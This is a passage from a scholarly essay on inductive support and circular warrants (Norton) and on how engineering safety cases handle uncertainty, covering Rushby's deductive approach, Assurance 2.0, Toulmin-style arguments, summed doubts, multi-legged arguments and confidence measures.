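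If the chain of warrants neither goes on forever nor stops, it must loop back on itself. The critics' regress then becomes a circle, and Hume's objection was that induction can be justified only by a circle. Norton agrees that there are circles but thinks they differ from Hume's. A universal *rule* of induction that justifies itself does so too easily. Wesley Salmon imagined a psychic who gazes into a crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing works, and learns that it does. Salmon also described a rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened. This rule has usually failed, so applying it to its own record implies that it will succeed next time. Since both good and bad rules can justify themselves in this way, doing so doesn't show which rule to follow.

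Norton holds that circles of facts don't have this defect, or have it only until scientists find more evidence. He mentions the conservation of mass and the conservation of energy, which Einstein's equation E = mc² merged into one law. Chemists' evidence for the first now supports the second, and physicists' evidence for the second supports the first. This circle is harmless because chemists had weighed their reagents, and physicists had measured heat and work, long before anyone connected the two laws. If we deleted either body of evidence, the other would remain.

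But Norton also makes the stronger claim that if each proposition of a science is individually well supported, "nothing further need be demanded". He compares a mature science to a sculpture of six rods joined only by cords under tension. No rod touches another, but the cords hold each one at both ends, so the sculpture stands even though it looks as if it must collapse.

Norton's condition that propositions be well supported fails if they can get all their support from other propositions in the structure. In an exact loop, A and B each conclusively support the other. Two scientists could therefore use their hypotheses to support each other and claim that both are well supported, without having made a single observation. The condition works only if "well supported" already excludes such cases, but then it includes the further demand that Norton says we don't need.

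Norton's own sculpture depends on outside support, because three of its rods have one end on a table. Without the table, the cords would still hold the rods in place relative to each other, but the whole sculpture would fall to the floor. Norton would presumably answer that empirical evidence plays the role of the table. He describes the propositions of a mature science as drawing all their support from an extensive body of empirical evidence, with other propositions serving as intermediaries. This reasonably describes physics or chemistry, where many separate observations bear on almost every important claim. With a circle of two or three claims, someone has to check which of them the observations bear on without help from the rest.

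## Deductive steps and uncertain evidence in safety cases

In the safety case for the braking controller, the engineers put the test results and inspections at the bottom, and each claim rests on something below it, so it is clear which claims the observations bear on directly. People who design such arguments disagree about how strong the inferences between the levels have to be.

Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, distinguished two kinds of doubt. Engineers may know too little about the system, its hazards and its environment, or they may reason badly from what they know. He thought logic could in principle resolve doubts about the reasoning, with software checking the steps, so the main challenge was to reduce doubts about knowledge.

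Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, used this distinction to interpret safety cases. Reviewers first weigh the evidence for each of the lowest-level claims, and accept a claim as a settled fact if the weight of its evidence crosses a threshold of credibility. They then use the accepted claims as premises and check that every further step is a valid deduction. All the uncertainty is therefore in the evidential steps, but Rushby still calls the whole argument inductive because those steps leave room for doubt.

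Some steps rest on both evidence and claims. For example, engineers might combine the claim that a prototype works with a record showing that the production controller runs the same software, and infer that the production controller works. Rushby would use the record to support a separate claim that the software is the same. Reviewers could then weigh the record separately and check a pure deduction from the two claims.

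### How much the evidence weighs

The obvious measure of evidence is the probability of the claim once we have the evidence. But that probability may be high only because it was high beforehand. Rushby therefore also asks how well the evidence discriminates between the claim C and its denial. One measure he mentions, from John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C)).

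It is 1 if the evidence E could not have occurred if C were false, 0 if E was equally likely whether C was true or false, and negative if E counts against C. The same comparison determined how strong the conjurer's bell was as evidence.

Rushby illustrates the difference with a program that passes its tests. His invented figures imply that the program had about a 98.5 per cent chance of being correct before testing. Because the testers might misjudge the results, an incorrect program would still pass 33 per cent of the time, while a correct one would nearly always pass. After a pass, the probability that the program is correct is 99.5 per cent, but the test added only one percentage point, and the measure above is only about 0.5.

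Suppose the testers first check that the program's specification is clear enough to test against. In Rushby's model, an incorrect program then passes only 13 per cent of the time, and the measure rises to 0.76. The probability of correctness after a pass rises only from 99.5 to about 99.9 per cent. Someone who looked only at that probability might think the extra check was a waste of money.

Rushby says he chose these numbers arbitrarily. He recommends such calculations as exercises to sharpen people's judgement, and leaves it to them to decide whether to accept a claim.

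### Why Rushby wants deductive reasoning steps

One of Rushby's reasons is that safety cases are too large for anyone to take in as a whole, so reviewers have to check them a step at a time. For a deductive step, they ask only whether the lower claims imply the higher one. For an inductive step, they also have to ask whether the gap between the lower claims and the higher one matters, and whether the engineers have dealt with it elsewhere in the case.

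He also argues that nobody can estimate the size of the gap. Adding some missing premise would presumably make an inductive step deductive. If the engineers knew anything about that premise, it would be irresponsible to leave it out. Since they left it out, they must know nothing about it, so they can't say how much doubt it causes.

This argument proves less than Rushby claims. Suppose a carmaker reviews a hundred old hazard lists and finds that eight missed a hazard. It then has some reason to put the chance of a gap in its newest list at about 8 per cent, even though it has no idea what the missing hazard might be. Rushby could reply that the carmaker should add the premise "the list is complete" and treat the old lists as evidence for it. But the chance of a gap would still be about 8 per cent, as we would expect from Magnus's objection that such steps move risk without reducing it.

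Rushby comes close to admitting this when he discusses standards that demand less for less dangerous systems. DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software three levels down. Regulators could relax a safety case by accepting weaker evidence for the same claims, or by accepting weaker claims that no longer imply the conclusion. Rushby approves of the first and rejects the second, although he grants that someone could see no real difference between them. He argues that reviewers have a rigorous procedure for checking deductive steps but none for checking inductive ones. This is a better argument than the one from ignorance because it is about what reviewers can do, not about reducing the risk.

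### Natural language deductivism

In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) describes his approach as a systematic version of natural language deductivism, for which he cites the philosopher Leo Groarke. On this view, we should read ordinary arguments as attempts at valid deductions. Their premises, unlike those of mathematical proofs, are only reasonable or plausible, so their conclusions are too.

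For example, someone who says "the street is wet, so it has rained" seems to assume that the street gets wet only when it rains. Adding that premise makes the argument valid. The premise is plausible but not certain, since a street-cleaning lorry may have wet the street. The argument can't make the conclusion more certain than this premise.

Rushby reports that the philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the name as a criticism, to stress that deductions do not adequately represent informal argument. He adopts the label "with pride" because he is concerned with safety cases, not arguments in general. The difference matters because engineers write their own arguments and can revise them until they are willing to defend the premises, while a philosopher interpreting a stranger's remark about the weather has to guess which premise the stranger had in mind.

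### Assurance 2.0

Rushby and the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield have developed these ideas into a method. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, allow only five kinds of argument step, which they call blocks:

- *Evidence incorporation* goes from a piece of evidence to a claim about what it measured.
- *Substitution* goes from a claim about one property or description of the system to a claim about another.
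- *Concretion* replaces a vague claim with a precise one.
- *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts, such as one for each hazard.
- *Calculation* works out a value in one claim from values in others.

They have since added a sixth block, for arguments that refute a claim.

A block usually has a *side-claim*, a condition under which the subclaims imply the claim above them. In logic, a side-claim is another premise. "If the list is complete, then dealing with the listed hazards makes the controller safe" is equivalent to "if the list is complete and the engineers have dealt with the listed hazards, the controller is safe". In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) nevertheless keep side-claims separate from other premises, because side-claims are often the main source of the remaining doubt.

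The method also divides each use of evidence into two steps, in which engineers first state what they measured and then what it means for safety. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, show why with a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because the counts came only from planes that had survived, they showed that a plane could return with a badly damaged fuselage and suggested that planes with badly damaged engines had not returned. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armour where the returning planes had no holes, although the higher count for the fuselage had seemed to favour armouring it.

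The counts were correct, but the inference from damage to survival was wrong. In their 2025 method, Bloomfield and Rushby normally treat the measured claim as certain, given the evidence, and estimate a probability for the step from that claim to the useful claim. That step looks like reasoning, because it is an inference from one claim to another. So Rushby's statement that all uncertainty is in the evidence is true only if the interpretation of the evidence counts as part of the evidence.

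A finished case also has to be *indefeasible*, which means no credible new information would change the decision to use the system. Rushby explains this with Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock. Alice looks at a clock that reads two, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she would lose that reason if she learned that the clock had stopped. In an engineering review, someone would ask how she knew the clock was working.

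Engineers can meet this requirement without being certain. If ten thousand test stops are too few, the engineers can run more. But if they tested an old version of the software, more stops on that version will not help. Rushby wants engineers to rule out every defeater of the second kind, and to manage the limits of sampling by deciding how much testing is enough. Some doubts will remain, such as whether a system built to survive two simultaneous faults might suffer three. Engineers may accept such a doubt if they have examined it, judged the risk small enough and written it down.

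Bloomfield and Rushby are also less strict about deduction than their slogans suggest. They ask for steps that are "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In their two-page summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), they tell engineers to flag any inductive step and take special care with it.

### The braking controller as a deduction

With the two added premises, the engineers' argument for the controller is:

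1. The engineers have dealt with the failure to brake.
2. They have dealt with unprompted braking.
3. They have dealt with uneven braking.
4. The controller has no other hazards.
5. If the engineers have dealt with every hazard, the controller is safe enough.
6. Therefore, the controller is safe enough for this car on public roads.

Line 4 is the completeness premise, and line 5 connects hazards with safety. In Assurance 2.0, this argument is a decomposition block, and these two lines are its side-claim.

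No test of the controller can show directly that the list is complete. Rushby suggests looking at the method the engineers used to search for hazards, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked in the past. The measure of weight helps separate good evidence of this kind from bad. Suppose a second team looks for hazards and finds nothing new, as it would if the list were complete. If the list had a gap, a team with different training and methods might overlook it 30 per cent of the time. Its report would then score (1 − 0.3)/(1 + 0.3), or about 0.54. A team using the same checklist as the first might overlook the gap 90 per cent of the time, and its report would score only about 0.05. These percentages are invented, but they show why a second team using the same checklist adds very little evidence that the list is complete.

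Line 5 is easy to get wrong, although it looks like a truism. Suppose "safe enough" means at most ten dangerous failures per billion hours of driving, and the engineers count a hazard as dealt with once it causes at most five. Three such hazards could together cause fifteen, so line 5 would be false. The engineers could repair it by allowing four failures for one hazard and three for each of the others. The total would then be at most ten, whether or not the failures tend to happen together.

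They also have to measure these rates in the finished car, because a backup circuit that prevents the failure to brake might send false signals and cause unprompted braking. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require a side-claim about hazards to cover them "both individually and in combination".

Whether we can infer a property of a system from the properties of its parts depends on the property and on how the parts fit together. Rushby points out that an aeroplane isn't safe just because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. But a limit on a system's running time can follow from limits on its parts. If three parts run one after another and take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, and passing data between them takes at most 1 millisecond in total, the system takes at most 10 milliseconds.

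Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed after a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. According to Rushby, the MCAS software met its requirements as far as anyone knows, and the flaws were in the requirements. A valid argument that the software was correct would therefore have shown nothing about the safety of the aircraft without the further premise that correct software would be safe. Rushby suspects that deductive arguments are easier to construct for the correctness of software than for safety.

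The evidence for completeness is also inductive. A search method that found every hazard in earlier controllers will find every hazard in this one only if this one is similar enough. Norton would call that similarity a warranting fact and ask for evidence of it. A carmaker that replaces ordinary control software with a machine-learning system may no longer have such evidence, however good its record.

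### Where the induction enters

Norton's phrase "locally deductive but globally inductive" means something different when applied to the controller's safety case than it does in the Moon test. It still seems to fit the safety case, because the reasoning steps are deductive and the conclusion goes beyond the tests and inspections.

If all the uncertain evidence in the safety case turned out well, lines 1 to 5 would be true. The controller would then have to be safe enough, because the rest is deduction, so no inductive risk would remain. In the Moon test, Norton's pair would still carry inductive risk even with exact measurements and a true premise about matter. The world with two forces would still be possible, and both of Newton's hypotheses are false in that world.

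In a safety case, only the reasoning steps are "locally deductive", and the evidential steps make the whole argument inductive. In Norton's pairs, the steps that use the evidence are also deductive, and the inductive part comes when someone accepts both hypotheses instead of just supposing them.

The warrants also differ in source. Norton's hypotheses warrant each other, whereas the claim that the hazard list is complete rests on how the engineers searched for hazards. The steps in the safety argument run in one direction, and Bloomfield and Rushby require the argument to contain no circles.

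The safety case therefore resembles Marie Curie's inference more than Newton's. Curie relied on a general fact about crystals, and the engineers rely on a general fact about their list, supported by experience with other systems. If they can only say that their search generally finds everything, they are in the same position as Curie with the weakened form of Haüy's Principle. The argument for the controller is therefore equally strong whether or not Norton's account of mutual support succeeds.

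Norton's idea of inductive debt applies more easily to safety cases. When engineers suspect a gap but can't yet describe it, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side-claim that something is missing. This makes the step formally deductive, and the unsupported side-claim marks the work as unfinished. Like Norton's scientists, the engineers can then continue their work, but they have to supply the missing support or openly accept the risk before the system enters service.

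### Toulmin's alternative

Other safety engineers see no need to make the steps deductive. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) traces all the usual notations for safety arguments back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described the elements of inductive arguments in the 1950s. Hawkins calls safety arguments "mostly inductive" because the argument and evidence make the claims probable without proving them.

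In Toulmin's terms, the argument about the controller might look like this:

- **Data:** the engineers have dealt with the three hazards that their search found.
- **Warrant:** a controller is generally safe once its makers have dealt with the hazards found by such a search.
- **Backing:** the safety record of earlier controllers.
- **Qualifier:** very probably.
- **Claim:** the controller is safe enough.
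- **Rebuttal:** unless the search missed a hazard.

The deductive version contains much the same information, but it turns the exception into a premise. The engineers write "the search missed no hazard" instead of "unless the search missed a hazard".

Hawkins and Rushby agree that nobody can prove a system safe, but they disagree about whether the uncertainty should also appear in the steps between claims. Some authors go further than Hawkins, saying that complexity and uncertainty make deductive safety arguments impossible. Rushby emphatically rejects this because he thinks the whole point of a safety case is to manage complexity and uncertainty.

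Critics of the deductive form can object that it hides doubt. The premise "The controller has no other hazards" has no qualifier, although everyone involved knows that it is only probable. Once its evidence crosses the threshold, the premise counts as true in the deduction, whereas a conclusion in Toulmin's form keeps the qualifier "very probably". The problem grows with the number of such premises, because doubts that are each small enough to accept can together be too large.

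Engineers can also make an argument valid by adding a premise that nearly restates the conclusion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a type of argument that relies mainly on deduction. In its example, data validation, model robustness and human oversight each meet their own acceptance criteria, "and together they ensure overall system safety". If the quoted words are a premise, the argument is valid, but a reviewer would still need to know, for instance, whether the human overseers would notice the particular errors the model makes.

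A related objection comes from the philosophy of science. A metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless it is encased in something rigid or someone is hammering one end flat. Carl Hempel argued that we can't list all such exceptions in advance. If he was right about a metal bar, engineers are very unlikely to be able to list every condition that a car's safety depends on.

Rushby answers that the engineers have to claim that the conditions they listed are sufficient and give evidence for that claim, but they don't need to list every exception. He insists that "this is not a trick". An engineer who offers an inductive step admits that there may be other conditions, but doesn't have to show how close the step comes to a deduction. With a deductive step, the engineer makes a definite claim that one overlooked hazard would prove false, so reviewers know what to attack.

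Assurance 2.0 also provides ways to record the doubt that the premises conceal. Reviewers can attach a defeater to any claim or step, and the engineers have to answer it or list it as a remaining risk. In the 2025 version, assessors estimate their confidence in the side-claims and, where relevant, in the strength of an inference. Allowing for uncertainty in a step as well as in the evidence gives up part of Rushby's original position. The objection about hidden doubt therefore applies mainly to engineers who adopt the deductive form without the rest of the method.

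Hawkins keeps doubt visible in a different way, by separating the *risk argument*, about what causes each hazard and what prevents it, from *confidence arguments*, about matters such as the quality of the tests or the competence of the staff. He thinks mixing them produces long, rambling documents in which readers lose sight of the risk. Rushby objects that nobody can say how much a confidence argument adds to an inductive step, or how many are enough. The two approaches still overlap in practice, because Bloomfield and Rushby also keep the details of the hazard analysis out of the main argument, leaving only a side-claim that it can be relied on.

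Experience doesn't yet show which approach catches more mistakes. Barrett and colleagues, who apply Assurance 2.0 to AI, report that at most two of the nineteen practitioners in a recent study named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence in a safety case.

The best-known failure of a safety case concerned the completeness premise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft was lost in Afghanistan, and Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review. Haddon-Cave, as quoted by Hawkins, found that the aircraft's safety case had "missed the key dangers" and that preparing it with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. A deductive version would have required someone to state and defend the claim that the list of dangers was complete. This might have exposed the problem if a reviewer had insisted on good evidence. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that the safety case had been essentially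 a paperwork exercise, and people who treat it that way can claim to have identified all hazards without good evidence.

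## How doubt about warranting facts accumulates

The deduction for the braking controller has five premises, and the engineers may be slightly unsure of each. The *doubt* about a claim is the probability that it is false. A simple theorem puts an upper limit on the doubt about the conclusion, given the doubt about each premise.

### The sum of the doubts

Philosophers associate the theorem with Ernest Adams, who studied uncertainty in deductive arguments. As Adams and Levine state it, the doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises.

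The proof is short. If all the premises of a valid argument are true, so is its conclusion. The conclusion can therefore be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. So, for premises P₁ to Pₙ and a conclusion C,

doubt(C) ≤ doubt(P₁) + doubt(P₂) + … + doubt(Pₙ).

Suppose that, for each of the three hazards, the engineers have a 1 per cent doubt about whether they have dealt with it. They also have a 5 per cent doubt about whether the hazard list is complete, and a 1 per cent doubt about the premise that a controller is safe enough once its makers have dealt with every hazard. These doubts add up to 9 per cent, so the probability that the controller is safe enough is at least 91 per cent, however the five premises depend on each other.

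The actual doubt may be much smaller, because a conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, the engineers may have missed a hazard that never matters.

The conclusion of a nearly deductive step can be false even if all its premises are true, so we add the probability of that to the bound. Suppose the engineers leave out the premise that the list is complete. The remaining four premises have a total doubt of 4 per cent. The step from them to the conclusion can fail only if the list is incomplete, so its doubt is at most 5 per cent. The total is still 9 per cent.

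Moving the doubt hasn't changed how much doubt there is, as we would expect from Magnus's objection. *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* shows that doubt can always be moved this way in principle, but argues that people don't reason like this.

For a long argument, we apply the bound one step at a time. The doubt about the final conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about all the starting premises, plus the doubt about each nearly deductive step. Deductive steps add no doubt, but an argument made entirely of them can still leave us with little confidence if it needs enough premises.

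### Thirty claims and the preface paradox

Suppose a safety case needs thirty claims to be true, and each has a probability of 0.99. The probability that all thirty are true depends on how their failures overlap:

- If no two of them can be false together, at least one is false with probability 30 × 0.01, or 0.30, so all are true with probability 0.70.
- If they are independent, all are true with probability 0.99³⁰, or 0.74.
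- If they are all false in exactly the same circumstances, all are true with probability 0.99.

With only two claims, the possible range would have been 0.98 to 0.99. In *Degradation in Probability Logic*, Wallmann and Kleiter study other forms of inference in which adding premises also widens the range of possible probabilities for the conclusion.

In the worst case, small doubts about individual premises add up to certainty that the conclusion is false. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, one of which must win, each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. Someone who accepts "this ticket will lose" for every ticket can deduce that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Adams and Levine point out that this paradox depends on having many premises. Two or three premises with so little doubt could not lead to a conclusion that is certainly false.

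The *preface paradox*, which the philosopher David Makinson described in 1965, is closer to a safety case. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. In the preface she writes that the book no doubt contains errors, because long books do. Each of her beliefs is reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

The paradox arises because two attractive rules conflict. The first is to accept any claim whose probability passes a threshold, such as 0.95. The second is to accept whatever follows from the claims we have accepted. Each of the thirty claims passes the threshold, but the probability that all of them are true is only 0.74 if they are independent. Six such claims are enough to bring the probability below 0.95. A higher threshold only increases the number of claims needed, unless the threshold is 1.

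Nešić (2021) describes an approach that many authors on safety cases share, in which assessors calculate their belief in a claim and treat the claim as true if the result exceeds a threshold. This can hide the remaining doubt, and Rushby's threshold for the lowest-level claims can do the same if nobody keeps track of it. If an engineer's conclusion depends on thirty claims all being true, an error in any one of them undermines it, whereas readers can still use the rest of a book that contains a few errors.

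The bound also shows how strict a threshold has to be. To guarantee a total doubt of at most 5 per cent with thirty claims, the engineers must keep the average doubt per claim to at most 0.17 per cent. They can accept a higher average only if they know something about how the failures overlap.

### One fact behind many steps

Engineers often do know that failures overlap, because many steps rely on the same warranting fact. Suppose the carmaker tests a prototype and draws thirty conclusions about the production controller. All thirty inferences rely on both controllers running the same software, which has a probability of 0.95. If the software differs, they all fail. If it is the same, each holds independently with probability 0.999.

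All thirty then hold with probability 0.95 × 0.999³⁰, or 0.92. A reviewer who examines them one at a time will find that each holds with probability 0.95 × 0.999, or 0.949. If she wrongly treats them as independent, she will count the same doubt about the software thirty times and calculate 0.949³⁰, or 0.21.

The sum of doubts is even less useful if she applies it to the thirty inferences separately. Each has a doubt of about 0.051, so the sum is about 1.5, and an upper limit on a probability is uninformative when it exceeds 1. If the engineers instead list "both controllers run the same software" once, as a separate premise, the sum is 0.05 + 30 × 0.001, or 0.08, and the bound guarantees a probability of at least 0.92. Listing a shared warranting fact separately lets a reviewer calculate the risk much more accurately, though it doesn't reduce the risk.

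It also shows the engineers where further work would help most. Halving the separate doubts about all thirty inferences would raise the probability from 0.92 to about 0.94, while halving the doubt about the software would raise it to about 0.95 and might only require comparing two files.

Sharing has the opposite effect when engineers offer separate *lines of argument*, also called legs, for the same claim. Suppose each of two lines establishes the claim unless something in it is wrong, which happens 5 per cent of the time. The claim can be false only if both lines fail. If they fail independently, both fail 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of the time.

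Now suppose both lines rely on one fact that is false 2 per cent of the time. Each line still fails 5 per cent of the time in total, so when the shared fact is true, each must fail about 3.06 per cent of the time for reasons of its own. Both lines then fail with probability

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.021,

which is about eight times the figure for independent lines.

Treating failures as independent can therefore understate the risk. A shared warranting fact concentrates failures in the same circumstances. This makes it more likely that thirty inferences all hold, so assuming independence was far too pessimistic in that case. It also makes it more likely that two lines of argument fail together, so the same assumption is far too optimistic when only one of them has to hold.

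### How much a second line of argument adds

Regulators have accepted separate lines of argument in real safety cases. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used two such lines, or "legs", to address how often the main protection system's software would fail when the reactor needed it. But until the early 2000s, nobody had a formal theory of how much confidence a second leg adds.

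Bloomfield and Littlewood began such a theory in *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003) and presented a later version of the work in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004). They treat a leg as some evidence and some assumptions that together support a claim with a certain confidence. In one of their examples, a protection system goes through 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the simulations represent real use, this gives 99 per cent confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands.

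If the engineers are only 99 per cent sure that the simulations are representative, their doubt about the claim roughly doubles, to 2 per cent. Bloomfield and Littlewood reach this figure by cautiously treating the claim as false whenever the simulations are unrepresentative. More tests of the same kind would reduce only the doubt that comes from limited testing. The 1 per cent doubt about whether the simulations are representative would remain even after a million successful tests.

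A second leg based on a different assumption can reduce that remaining part. Suppose each of two testing legs has a 10 per cent chance of resting on a false assumption, and leaves a further doubt of 10 per cent even if its assumption is true. Either leg alone gives 81 per cent confidence. Together they give 89.1 per cent if the assumptions are independent, and 85.5 per cent if there is a 5 per cent chance that both are false. If the two assumptions are always false together, the second leg adds nothing.

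These figures are also cautious because Bloomfield and Littlewood give no extra credit when both assumptions are true. On the most optimistic view, which they call perhaps unrealistic, two sound legs would make the claim certain. Confidence with independent assumptions would then be 97.2 per cent instead of 89.1. We therefore need to know how the evidence combines as well as how the assumptions do.

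Combining legs of different kinds can work better. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification leaves no doubt about the program if the specification is right. With 10 per cent doubt about the specification, the proof gives 90 per cent confidence. Adding one of the testing legs raises this to 98.1 per cent, again if the assumptions are independent.

Bloomfield and Littlewood suspect that doubts about different warranting facts would not be independent. If engineers discover that their tests did not represent real use, they have learned that they understand the system less well than they thought, so they should also become less sure of the specification. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physical constants, such as the speed of light, which found that for more than a century many separate research groups were overconfident about the accuracy of their estimates, even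 though different people checked the results.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined a proof leg and a testing leg in more detail. In the proof leg, engineers verify the program against its specification. In the testing leg, they run the program and use an *oracle*, a means of deciding whether each output is correct. The legs are connected because people who misunderstood what the system should do may have got both the specification and the oracle wrong. Littlewood and Wright represented these connections in a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities whose arrows show what depends on what.

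In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12 per cent about the claim that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands. Together the legs leave 4.5 per cent, which is a large improvement, but multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4 per cent.

In another example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80 per cent chance of being right. The oracle has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong if the specification is wrong, and a 12.5 per cent chance if the specification is right. The proof alone leaves 12 per cent doubt, the tests alone leave 7.4 per cent, and both together leave 6.2 per cent, so the proof adds little to the tests.

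A flawless test result can even lower confidence. In an extreme example, an expert starts out 99.6 per cent confident in the claim, but that confidence falls to 66.8 per cent after the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure.

The expert's starting beliefs explain why. He expected a correctly specified system to fail about once in 2,500 demands. That rate is low enough to satisfy the claim, but it would produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests, so seeing none is suspicious. Littlewood and Wright assume that a faulty oracle passes every test, so a faulty oracle would fully explain the lack of failures. The expert's doubt about the oracle therefore rises from 0.6 per cent to 47 per cent. Because he thinks a faulty oracle usually goes with a faulty specification, and a faulty specification with an unreliable system, he also loses confidence in the system.

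As with the conjurer's bell, the evidence lowers confidence because it is more probable if the claim is false, in this example about 120 times as probable. This can happen only if the record is surprising even for a good system, some fault in the checking would explain it, and that fault is more likely when the system is bad.

A second leg can do similar damage. Littlewood and Wright give an example with these levels of confidence in the claim:

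| | Without a proof | With a successful proof |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 80.0% | 96.6% |
| With 10,006 successful tests | 99.96% | 96.7% |

Each leg supports the conclusion on its own, but adding the proof to the tests raises doubt about the conclusion from about 0.04 to 3.3 per cent. In this example, a program almost never passes verification against a correct specification unless it is perfect, and the expert thinks fewer than one program in a hundred is perfect. Every program passes against a wrong specification. A successful proof therefore raises doubt about the specification from 0.04 to nearly 4 per cent. Without tests, the proof still helps overall because it also excludes many unreliable programs. Once the tests have excluded most of those programs, the proof's main effect is to increase doubt about the specification.

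Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real experts hold such beliefs, and some of the numbers look unrealistic. They found these cases partly by computer search, and they strengthen the effect by assuming that a wrong specification or oracle always produces a pass. In their model, the effect disappears for test evidence if the claim is that the system never fails. A perfect system passes every test, so a clean record cannot be more probable if the claim is false than if it is true.

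Still, the examples show that one more favourable result can reduce confidence in a safety claim. They also suggest a remedy for testers who doubt their oracle, which is to plant a known fault in the program and see whether the oracle reports it.

### Confidence in a whole safety case

Anyone who wants a figure for a complete safety case has to repeat such calculations at every step. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argued that no single measurement can express confidence. They separately assess how well the evidence and argument support the claims, possible reasons for doubting them, and the doubts that remain. They also use probabilities, but only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound.

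Bloomfield and Rushby first offered two calculations, the sum of the doubts about the subclaims and the product of the confidences in them. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on software for their method, recommends the summed doubt for finding the weak parts of an argument and comparing arguments, but not for the overall decision. Their 2025 report no longer recommends either calculation for general use. Both give very low confidence at the top of a large argument, and both depend little on the argument's shape.

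They now choose a formula according to how the subclaims support the claim above them. Their example has three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | One minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| Independent, and all needed | Product of the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional confidences | 0.76 |
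| Each covers an equal, separate part of the possible problems | Average | 0.85 |
| Each addresses the whole claim, and they fail independently | One minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

(The third calculation uses two further estimates, 0.89 for the second subclaim if the first is true and 0.95 for the third if both of the others are.)

The same three confidences can therefore lead to anything from 0.55 to 0.997, and choosing the wrong formula may do more harm than a poor estimate of any one subclaim. Multiplying the confidences is right in an AI safety case where Barrett and colleagues considered the claim that a developer would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. The developer must detect a new kind of attack, then revise the safety case, then take the system offline. They put confidence in these stages at 48, 81 and 56 per cent, which gives a product of about 22 per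 cent. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this product is exact because each figure assumes the earlier stages succeeded. Summing the doubts instead would give a confidence of 0.

The average is more questionable. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a weighted average for arguments that deal with hazards separately. In their example, 60 per cent of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30 per cent from another alone, and 10 per cent from everything else, including both hazards together. If confidence that the engineers have dealt with these situations is 90, 95 and 80 per cent respectively, the weighted average is 90.5 per cent. But if the top claim requires them to have dealt with all three, its probability cannot exceed the 80 per cent of the least certain subclaim. By the sum of doubts, it could be as low as 65 per cent.

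The average would be right if only one of the three situations were ever going to arise and the weights were their probabilities. But a large fleet of cars will meet all three, so 90.5 per cent is better understood as the share of the risk that the engineers can expect to have removed. That share is useful, but it isn't the probability that the deduction's premises are true. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their logical assessment requires every subclaim to be true, while their measure of confidence adds up the concerns that the subclaims eliminate.

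They then multiply the result by the confidence in the side-claim. For example, testing and an automated analysis of the code might give 95 and 90 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code. If the two methods fail independently, the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. With only 90 per cent confidence in the side-claim that the methods are different enough, this falls to 89.5 per cent, less than from testing alone. It falls this far because the formula counts the confidence as zero if the side-claim is false, even though the test results would still stand.

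### Counting eliminated defeaters

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed an alternative that avoids probabilities. Engineers list the reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, and become more confident in the claim as they eliminate them. If they have eliminated two of three defeaters, they record their confidence as 2|3, which is not a fraction and does not mean the same as 4|6. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who thought we learn by ruling out alternatives rather than by collecting favourable cases.

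The count has an advantage over a probability because a reviewer can see which doubts the engineers have removed and which remain. It also works when nobody has a basis for assigning probabilities to the warranting facts, so it avoids Norton's objection to made-up numbers. But it gives every defeater the same weight. If a braking controller scores 29|30, the remaining doubt may be trivial, or it may be that the hazard list is incomplete. Engineers could also improve the score by splitting a minor defeater into ten smaller ones and eliminating them all.

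The count omits defeaters that nobody has thought of, so a careless team with a short list may score better than a careful team with a long one. There is also no rule, like the sum of doubts, for working out how much the remaining defeaters matter together. The count is therefore a better record of work than measure of how likely the claim is to be true.

### The NASA review

Graydon and Holloway's review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), covered twelve methods. Five used Bayesian networks, one used weighted averages, and six used theories of evidence that treat a lack of evidence differently from evidence against a claim.

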